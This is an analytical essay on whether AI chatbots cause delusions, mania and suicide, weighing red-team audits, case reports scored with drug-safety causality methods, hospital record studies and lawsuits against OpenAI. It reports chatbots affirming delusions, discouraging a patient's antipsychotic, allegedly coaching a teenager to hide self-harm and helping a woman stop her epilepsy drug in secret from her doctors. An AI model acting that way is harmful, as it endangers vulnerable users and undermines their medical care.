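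The audit can't show how often real users receive harmful replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the simulated users to provoke a failure and ended most conversations early if those users succeeded. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but ordinary users don't set out to make a chatbot fail.

Experts also disagree about which replies are harmful. When 27 clinicians rated extracts from the audit, their scores correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores and at only 0.41 with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, some put immediate safety first, while others cared more about keeping the person engaged. Nicholls and colleagues'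 raters reached 0.86, probably in part because they scored specific behaviour, such as whether a reply accepted the delusion, which raters can agree on even if they disagree about the best reply.

Two studies use real conversations instead of an invented user. Stanford researchers built DelusionEval, which takes transcripts from users with delusions and has a new model reply at each point. Every model they tested showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbot, though none was free of it. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of transcripts, because conversations that became notable for going wrong are likely to contain unusually bad replies.

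The other study, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), used an AI model to score 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in four countries had donated. The model rated about one in five as high-risk. When the model also had access to what users had revealed in earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The conversations came from real people asking about real symptoms, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella interpret the scores as measures of risk, not realised harm, because an AI model assigned them rather than a clinician.

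### From a dangerous reply to an injured person

Tests of chatbot replies are strong evidence of dangerous behaviour. Separate teams with different scripts and raters have found that widely used models reinforce delusions, so an intelligence analyst could have high confidence in that judgement. The same tests are very indirect evidence of injury. To cause injury, a real user has to reach a similar point in a conversation, receive a similar reply and believe it. The belief must then become a delusion that would otherwise have been milder or not developed at all. The tests cover none of these steps, so a GRADE reviewer would treat the replies as a surrogate outcome.

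The Wren example shows that the missing steps determine whether a better test result means less harm. Suppose an update cuts the share of test conversations in which Wren affirms a delusion from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100. Before the update, 330 users per million developed a delusion each year, 30 more than would have done so without Wren. If affirming replies caused all 30 extra cases, and the harm is proportional to the number of such replies, the total falls by 27, to 303. If Wren instead caused them by keeping people awake at night, the total stays at 330.

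## Case reports and studies of patient records

A case report starts with a patient who fell ill, so it can supply some of the steps missing from tests of chatbot replies, which end before anyone is hurt. It can establish that a real person received a dangerous reply, believed it and acted on it, and the order in which these events happened. If the clinician has the chat log, the report can also suggest how the chatbot may have done harm, such as by talking the patient out of taking medication.

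A case report can't show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. Drug-safety reviewers have the same problem when one patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Since the 1970s they have developed standard questions for judging whether the medicine caused the illness.

### The questions drug-safety reviewers ask

Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, compared ten methods for judging such cases. The methods draw on five questions:

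- Did the reaction follow the drug within a plausible time?
- Have other people reported the same reaction to it?
- Could something else explain the reaction?
- Did the patient improve when the drug was withdrawn?
- Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again?

The most persuasive evidence in a case report is usually that the harm returned when the person resumed using the model, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. But stopping and resuming use is only informative if little else changes at the same time.

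Two methods are common. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, has six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (awaiting more information) and unassessable. Raters choose a category by weighing the whole case. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues note in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017) that the guidance is deliberately not explicit. Roughly, a case is "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain the reaction, and "probable" if other explanations are unlikely.

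The Naranjo score, published in 1981, is more mechanical. Raters answer ten questions and add up the points. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Unlike ICD 203, neither method ties its words to percentages.

Raters often disagree about whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. Mouton and colleagues asked four experienced raters in South Africa to assess 48 suspected drug reactions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.61 on the WHO-UMC categories. Varallo and colleagues' raters, three of whom were pharmacy students, assessed 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. Their agreement was 0.36 on the same categories and 0.20 with the Naranjo score. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven raters used the Naranjo score on 40 cases, and their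 agreement was 0.45.

Naranjo's own team had reported much better agreement when assessors used the score (0.69 to 0.86) than when they relied on unaided judgement (0.21 to 0.37). Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which the score did no better than judgement. One reason for the difference may be that Naranjo's team used published case reports, which tend to be more complete than ordinary hospital notes.

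Raters disagree most about questions that call for judgement. In Naranjo's original work, they disagreed most about whether something else could have caused the reaction, which pharmacists and physicians answered differently. Most chatbot cases depend on that question. Raters agree more easily when a drug has a well-known effect that doctors can measure. For example, when two raters applied the WHO-UMC system to a patient with low blood sugar after insulin, both considered insulin a certain cause.

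### Mania after psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, published by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin in June 2026, describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and some in liquid form, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the next week he slept about five hours in total and became convinced that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He also had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department, and doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features.

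The man gave his doctors a transcript covering the time from after the drug use until he was waiting to be detained in hospital. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he "might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed, and recommended supplements.

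Some of the model's advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He had not asked it to be so supportive in this conversation, although Shah and Morrin point out that he may have done so in another. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested he speak to a doctor. That is only one reply, but it suggests a safer answer was available.

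The transcript is excellent evidence that ChatGPT gave dangerous replies, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT caused the manic episode. The drug use came first, and either the drugs or the lack of sleep could have caused mania without the chatbot. The heavy chatbot use may also have been a symptom of mania. The man's history doesn't settle the question, because he had taken psilocybin and ketamine a few times a year and had used AI for several years, apparently without a breakdown from either.

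His recovery doesn't show that ChatGPT caused his mania either. The hospital's care plan specified "no ChatGPT", and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. But he had also stopped taking drugs, agreed to take the antipsychotic olanzapine, received sleeping pills and begun therapy. During a later stay in a private unit, he was still mildly manic at first, refused olanzapine and recovered anyway. The last part of his recovery therefore didn't depend on olanzapine, but time and staying off drugs could explain it just as well as staying off ChatGPT.

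Here is one way to complete the Naranjo score for the chatbot and for the drugs. An unknown or inapplicable answer scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Chatbot | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
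| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had a similar exposure caused it before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **4** |

The chatbot and the drugs are both rated "possible" causes, although Shah and Morrin consider the drugs more likely. Both ratings depend on judgements that the score was supposed to replace. The drugs lose a point because an emerging bipolar disorder could also explain the episode. A rater who dismissed that possibility would give them 2 points instead of −1, for a total of 7 and a rating of "probable". A rater who thought the mania began before the long conversations would reduce the chatbot's total to 0, or "doubtful".

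The case report's abstract says the case "demonstrates" that chatbots may reinforce delusional beliefs and impair insight. Elsewhere, Shah and Morrin call the extent of any chatbot contribution speculative, which describes the evidence better.

The claim that ChatGPT hindered his treatment has more support. In the emergency department he declined olanzapine and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript contains such advice, which the drugs he had taken can't explain. But he could have refused because of the mania, since people in a manic episode often don't think they are ill. He also refused olanzapine later, when he was supposed to be off ChatGPT, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice. Any delay was probably short, because he agreed to take the drug once he was admitted.

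Under the WHO-UMC system, the chatbot is a "possible" cause of the episode. We could defend rating the chatbot's part in the refusal "probable" if we stretch the system to cover a decision. ICD 203's labels allow a finer distinction.

| Claim about this man | Likelihood | Confidence level and basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT triggered the episode | Very unlikely | Moderate: heavy drug use came first and could explain it |
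| ChatGPT made the episode worse | Roughly even chance | Low: its replies matched his beliefs, but mania can escalate without encouragement |
| ChatGPT contributed to his first refusal of olanzapine | Likely | Moderate: he cited its advice at the time and the transcript confirms it |

These ratings concern one man. Under GRADE, his case is very low-certainty evidence that chatbots raise the rate of mania among users or make patients in general refuse treatment.

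### A second episode after returning to ChatGPT

The 26-year-old woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT fell ill twice, so her case looks like a test of re-exposure. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that she was a medical professional with a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, and that she was taking methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She then spent another sleepless night asking GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother. It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also described "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy.

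Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and her delusions had gone by the time she was discharged a week later. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

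Augustin and colleagues summarise this as a relapse on returning to the chatbot after antipsychotic treatment ended. The sequence is accurate, but she was also taking the stimulant and missing sleep again. Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement from ChatGPT", and that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot. By then the service had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If GPT-4o's encouragement had been essential to her illness, a less compliant model should have made a relapse less likely.

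A rater applying the Naranjo scale mechanically would count the relapse as a return on re-exposure and give the chatbot a score of 5, or "probable". Methylphenidate, scored the same way, would get 6, with the extra point because psychosis is already a recognised side effect. A more careful rater would answer "unknown" to the re-exposure question for both, since neither was reintroduced alone, and both would drop to "possible".

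The evidence about her first episode is stronger. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. The logs show it elaborating on the idea that her brother had left something for her to find. They can't show that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT during a second night awake on a stimulant. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. This is probably right, but the chatbot could still be one of the causes. If her delusions required the lost sleep, the stimulant and the chatbot's encouragement, then each was a cause.

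### Cases with other explanations, and one with few

Other published cases have similar complications. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes AI-associated psychosis that occurred together with drug-induced psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. The log began three months before she reached hospital, so the chatbot use came before the crisis. But she also had a family history of mood disorder, had probably caught a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months after the crisis she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. A doctor writing up her case one month after the crisis would have had less reason to suspect an underlying illness.

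A Danish case from August 2026 is harder to attribute to other causes. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He gradually came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept confirming these ideas. He took no drugs, and a smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

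He and his psychiatrists believe the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that. He was under severe stress, with a dying relative and two newly ill parents, and bipolar disorder often first appears at around his age. Seven healthy months since then are reassuring but don't rule out bipolar disorder. He also kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward while his symptoms were easing, which suggests the conversations weren't sustaining his delusions, although he later admitted hiding some symptoms to get discharged. Even so, he hadn't taken drugs or lost sleep, so his case is much better evidence of a trigger than the others. "Possible" is still the safer WHO-UMC rating, but a rater could reasonably choose "probable".

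*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is fair for effects across a population, but it would be too strict for narrower claims about individuals, such as the claim that a chatbot's advice contributed to one man's refusal of a drug.

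### When cases alone are enough

Medicine does sometimes reach a causal conclusion from cases alone, as it has for one kind of psychosis. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and soon developed hallucinations. He had bromide poisoning from a health experiment he had begun after consulting ChatGPT.

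Doctors learned without a randomised trial that bromide, once a common sedative, can cause psychosis. They saw patients who took too much become confused or psychotic and recover as the drug left their bodies. A blood test can show that a patient has a toxic amount, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. *Adverse drug reactions*, a medical review, lists test results and the pattern of the illness alongside timing and re-exposure as ways to identify a drug reaction.

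A blood test can't show whether ChatGPT led the man to take bromide, because that depends on what the chatbot wrote and on whether he would have tried the experiment anyway.

AI-associated delusions lack the features that made bromide easy to identify. No test can detect a chatbot's influence, and people develop grandiose or paranoid delusions without ever using one. Even a delusion about ChatGPT does not by itself show that ChatGPT caused harm, since the chatbot may only have supplied the delusion's subject.

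Repeated withdrawal and re-exposure could make up for some of the weaknesses of a case report. If a patient became delusional three times, each within days of returning to a chatbot, and recovered each time after stopping, with no change in sleep, drugs or medication, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot caused the delusions in that patient. Doctors could not ethically arrange this, but patients do go back to chatbots on their own. Chat logs could then provide an exact record of every exposure, which drug reviewers rarely have. The doctor would need equally good records of other possible causes, including sleep, drugs and medication.

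More cases help only if they are informative. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that its reviewers typically need more than one case to identify a possible new side effect. They then assess the series with the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 set of considerations that includes timing, consistency and whether a larger dose has a larger effect. Ten more patients who took stimulants and stayed up all night with a chatbot would make the series more consistent, but would leave the same doubt about whether the stimulants or the lost sleep caused the harm.

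### Searching hospital records

Case reports reach journals because a clinician noticed something striking. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by searching the records of every patient in a health service. A Danish team searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients.

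Two assessors read the notes and judged that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The assessors also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

The figure of 38 includes patients whom a chatbot may not have harmed. The assessors looked for notes in which a chatbot *potentially* contributed to symptoms, and their examples included a chatbot that was merely the object of a delusion. Someone who already had paranoid delusions and came to believe that ChatGPT was spying on them could therefore count. Danish privacy rules prevented the team from describing individual patients, so outsiders can't tell how many cases were like this.

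The records also leave out many chatbot users. Only about one patient in 430 had any mention of a chatbot in their notes, which must be far below the share who used one. Staff did not ask about chatbots systematically, so a mention depended on somebody raising the subject. Even then, staff may not follow up. The Danish man with the diary told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued it. His psychiatrist read the log only after the man had contacted a journalist about his experience.

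Mentions of chatbots became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness. He fears that the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but awareness can also inflate a count, because a clinician who has read about "AI psychosis" may ask a deluded patient about ChatGPT and then blame it for an illness that would have developed anyway.

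Østergaard acknowledges that the study does not document a causal relationship, but argues that we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness. This is sensible advice, because caution is a small burden for most patients. Showing that chatbots cause harm would require a comparison with similar patients who did not use them.

The American study by Bergson and colleagues, published in October 2026, looked more closely at psychosis. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, which left 73. Two raters sorted these patients into three groups:

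| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 |
| Harmless chatbot use | 17 | 3 |
| AI in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 |

Patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use were as numerous as those whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to make worse. Some of the first group may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but AI can clearly become part of a delusion, as radio and television did. A delusion about AI therefore doesn't by itself show that a chatbot contributed to it.

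The study can't establish that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the raters chose the first group by whether the notes described worsening. It can compare those patients with the others, and the most notable difference is that a larger share of them were in a first episode. Vulnerability or reverse causation could produce this difference, but so could the way clinicians take notes. A doctor who meets a newly psychotic patient asks what has changed recently and may hear about long nights with ChatGPT. A patient who uses it to find recipes is more likely to mention this to a therapist who has known them for years, long after the first episode.

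Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases. In 18 it amplified existing symptoms, in six it became the object of a delusion, and in three it triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted none of their categories. Since 17 patients were in a first episode but only three cases counted as newly triggered, the raters must have judged that at least 14 of those first episodes were not triggered by a chatbot in a healthy person.

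This pattern fits the view that chatbots mostly worsen illnesses that are already developing. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Only one had a main diagnosis of drug-induced psychosis, so drugs may be less prominent in these cases than in the published case reports. But Bergson and colleagues give no figures for drug use or lost sleep, either of which could have contributed.

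The 18-to-3 ratio is fragile. Raters agreed on the chatbot's role 83.3% of the time, but two people assigning labels at random in the final proportions would agree about 47% of the time. The raters also had to infer from clinicians' notes, without chat logs, whether symptoms began before the chatbot use. A search of mental health records will also find few previously healthy people who had a brief episode and recovered without seeing a psychiatrist.

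Both studies rate very low under GRADE because neither has an unexposed comparison group. Vanderbilt's patients with harmless use don't provide one, since they used chatbots too. From the records and case reports together, an intelligence analyst could still draw a narrower conclusion, with moderate confidence, that chatbots have very likely made some patients' psychosis worse. Clinicians in two countries have independently described the same pattern, and several chat logs show how it could happen, but no case rules out every other explanation.

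## Lawsuits as evidence

Lawsuits may eventually produce evidence about AI-associated delusions that no hospital could obtain, because a court can order a company to hand over its records and make its staff answer questions under oath. A clinician who writes a case report depends on what the patient chooses to show. So far, lawsuits have mostly produced allegations. As far as public reports show, no lawsuit over an injury from a chatbot had reached a verdict by early December 2026.

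### What each stage of a suit adds

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which the plaintiff's lawyers write to persuade. They choose which facts to include, but they can't invent them. A lawyer who signs a complaint in California certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation. Complaints are most useful when they quote dated messages, because anyone with the full log can check the quotation. They are much weaker evidence of what caused the harm. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI. In the petition that led to the order, the plaintiffs' lawyers stated as fact that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They cited several papers, but the published evidence for a population effect still rates very low.

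The company then files an answer, in which it admits or denies the allegations and sets out its defences. Admissions are valuable because a company has little reason to admit a damaging allegation that is false. Denials add little because nearly every defendant makes them. An analyst can use the defences to identify other causes to investigate.

Before or instead of answering the complaint, the company may ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), the judge accepted the plaintiffs' allegation that the Uber app was a "product" and let the claim continue, leaving open whether they could later produce evidence for it. A ruling that lets a chatbot case proceed therefore isn't evidence that the chatbot caused harm. A dismissal on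 a point of law isn't evidence of safety either.

Headlines can make these rulings sound more important than they are. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a ruling in a case about a man's delusions. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge decided only that a similar case in state court might not resolve the whole dispute.

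In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This is usually the stage of a suit that adds most to the evidence. The plaintiffs can ask for internal tests, messages between engineers and records of rejected safety measures, and the company can ask for medical records and search histories. A judge can compel the company to produce unflattering figures that it could otherwise keep private.

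Discovery could provide some of the missing evidence about ordinary users. In a copyright case, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) called the dispute a possible first major test of whether litigants can obtain AI system logs. A similar sample in an injury case could show how often ChatGPT affirms delusional statements, but not which users had a delusion that a clinician would confirm. Much of what discovery produces stays confidential unless it becomes part of a public hearing or trial.

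Expert witnesses interpret the evidence. To argue that something caused a particular person's illness, a medical expert usually lists the possible causes and tries to rule out the alternatives, much as a drug-safety reviewer does. California judges must exclude opinions based on speculation, but two qualified experts can meet that standard and still disagree. Each side pays its own experts. In the copyright litigation, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI asked the court to strike a professor's paper because the professor's CV allegedly disclosed $100,000 in funding from a law firm on the other side. Such a paper can be sound, but a reviewer should check whether its methods were set in advance and whether anyone else has repeated the result.

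Most civil suits that survive this far end in a settlement, which is a contract to stop litigating, not a finding about the facts. Suppose a company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, losing would cost $30 million, and the trial itself would cost $2 million. Going to trial would cost it $5 million on average, so settling for $4 million saves money even though it expects to win. Plaintiffs with strong cases settle too, because they need the money or can't face a trial.

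In 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The judge let most of her claims proceed, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

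A verdict is a finding, but in a civil case the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which means a likelihood above 50%. A verdict for the plaintiff could therefore reflect anything from a "roughly even chance" to "almost certain" in ICD 203's terms, and the verdict form won't show which. In California, only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. They may find that a product caused harm if it was a substantial factor, even when drugs or an existing illness also contributed. A verdict for the company could mean that the jurors doubted that the product caused the harm, or that they accepted that it did but thought the design was reasonable.

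Jurors may also see less evidence than an outside analyst. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in social media cases should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. Violence at home is an obvious possible cause of poor mental health. A judge may have good reasons, such as the risk of prejudice, to exclude this evidence, but an analyst who then relied on the verdict would be relying on a decision that didn't take it into account.

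### The California cases and the states' suits

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the twelve suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431), so that one judge could manage them all. He paused the suits until a trial judge was in place. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the plaintiffs in two cases opposed it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include reinforcing delusional beliefs, endorsing suicidal thoughts and supplying information about self-harm.

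Progress since then has been procedural. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expects them to join the existing cases. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial date has been publicly reported.

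Coordination should make discovery more useful. The plaintiffs say in their petition that the original cases involve the same product and even the same version, so a document about how OpenAI tested that version would be relevant to all of them, mainly as evidence of whether the model gave dangerous replies. Each plaintiff would still need separate evidence that the model caused their harm.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and they cite encouragement of delusions among other harms. The eight October suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so an analyst should treat them as close to one source. A state can often win a case about misleading claims without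 proving that the product injured any particular person, so even if all nine states won, the courts might never have decided whether ChatGPT causes delusions.

### Two readings of one chat log

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the chatbot had become a "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about self-harm, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

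Fortune (2025) reports that in the log, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. After Raine attempted suicide in March, ChatGPT allegedly advised him on how to hide the marks.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same log. In its answer, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's further claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached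 out to people he trusted.

Both sets of numbers can be accurate. A reply that urges someone with suicidal thoughts to call a crisis line both mentions suicide and directs the person to seek help, so some of the 1,275 mentions may be among the 100 directions to seek help that OpenAI counted. Neither total shows when the replies came or what else they contained. A hundred referrals in the early months would not be very reassuring if the replies in the last week encouraged him. A few terrible replies could also misrepresent months of sensible ones, although a few may be enough to do harm.

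The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The accusation may be fair, but it doesn't mean the quotations are false. OpenAI also chose which totals to publicise, and the public can't check either side's selection.

Independent raters could read the full transcript and record, for each message in which Raine expressed suicidal thoughts, whether the reply directed him to help, gave him dangerous information or discouraged him from telling his family. If they put the results in date order, they could see whether ChatGPT became safer or more dangerous as the conversations went on. They could also check whether OpenAI quoted his remarks about his past fairly. To determine whether those remarks were accurate, the court would need medical records and testimony from people who knew him.

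A transcript can't show whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, so OpenAI and the parents both go too far if they rest a conclusion about cause on it alone. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but also more plausible that a dangerous reply would affect him, so they don't settle the question in OpenAI's favour. American courts generally don't excuse a defendant because the injured person was unusually vulnerable.

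Based on the public record, an intelligence analyst could say that ChatGPT very likely gave Raine some dangerous replies. The analyst could have moderate confidence in this, because the quotations come from a log that OpenAI also holds and could use to expose a fabrication. The analyst could have only low confidence in any judgement about whether those replies caused his death.

### A suit over delusions and a suit over epilepsy medication

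Jacob Irwin's suit, also part of JCCP 5431, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a theory of faster-than-light travel. Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum, spent more than 60 days in hospital in 2025 with mania and delusions. He had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, but this could have been a first episode of bipolar disorder, as it could have been for the Danish man who uploaded his diary.

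Irwin's chat log would show whether his conviction grew before or after ChatGPT praised the theory. The times of his messages would also give a rough record of when he was awake, from which a psychiatrist might tell whether he had stopped sleeping before the conversations became grandiose. If he had, emerging mania would better explain the first symptoms, although ChatGPT could still have made the episode worse.

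The part of the log in which ChatGPT explains what went wrong deserves almost no weight. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that when Irwin's mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong, it replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. A chatbot can't observe what it did to a person's mind, and it is likely to generate a plausible admission of fault when someone asks it what went wrong. Its earlier replies to Irwin are much better evidence.

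Other suits make narrower claims about delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and says it drove him deeper into them. He alleges only that ChatGPT made his illness worse. His diagnosis makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT triggered the illness.

A suit from October 2026 involves a shorter chain of causes. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she allegedly went from 400 milligrams a day to zero. Her parents also say the chatbot advised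 her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

Most steps in this chain can be checked. The chat log should show what ChatGPT advised, and pharmacy records or a blood sample could show whether she stopped the drug. Doctors already know that stopping a seizure drug can bring seizures back and that seizures can kill. But in cases about delusions, the disputed step is how the chatbot's words affected the user's mind.

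The epilepsy case still has two gaps. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication, so the court needs evidence about how the woman died. She might also have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. If the log shows that she had already decided to stop and asked only for a schedule, the strongest remaining argument would be that ChatGPT should have sent her to a doctor, who could have talked her out of it or reduced the dose safely. No court has yet tested these allegations. Because they concern medication advice, they would add almost nothing to the evidence that long conversations cause delusions, even if all of them were true.

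### The doubled-risk rule

Courts sometimes use a population effect to decide individual cause. If the risk ratio is RR, then out of every RR cases among exposed people, one would have occurred anyway and RR − 1 are extra. The extra cases are therefore this fraction of the total:

(RR − 1) / RR

When an exposure exactly doubles the risk, half of the cases among exposed people are extra, beyond the number expected without the exposure. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, a court may reason that a randomly chosen case among exposed people is more likely than not to be one of the extra ones, and that the plaintiff therefore meets the civil standard of proof.

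| Risk ratio | Extra cases as a share of all cases among the exposed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (Wren) | 9% |
| 1.59 (Lark) | 37% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

In 1995 a federal appeals court used this reasoning under California law in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The court required the plaintiffs to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and they couldn't.

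The invented trials of Lark show how demanding the rule is. Reviewers using GRADE had moderate certainty that heavy use of Lark 1 causes an important increase in relapses. Yet a patient who relapsed while using it would have only a 37% chance of being one of the extra cases, and would lose in court without other evidence. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.08 to 2.34, which puts that chance between 7% and 57%, so the trials can't rule out a chance above 50%.

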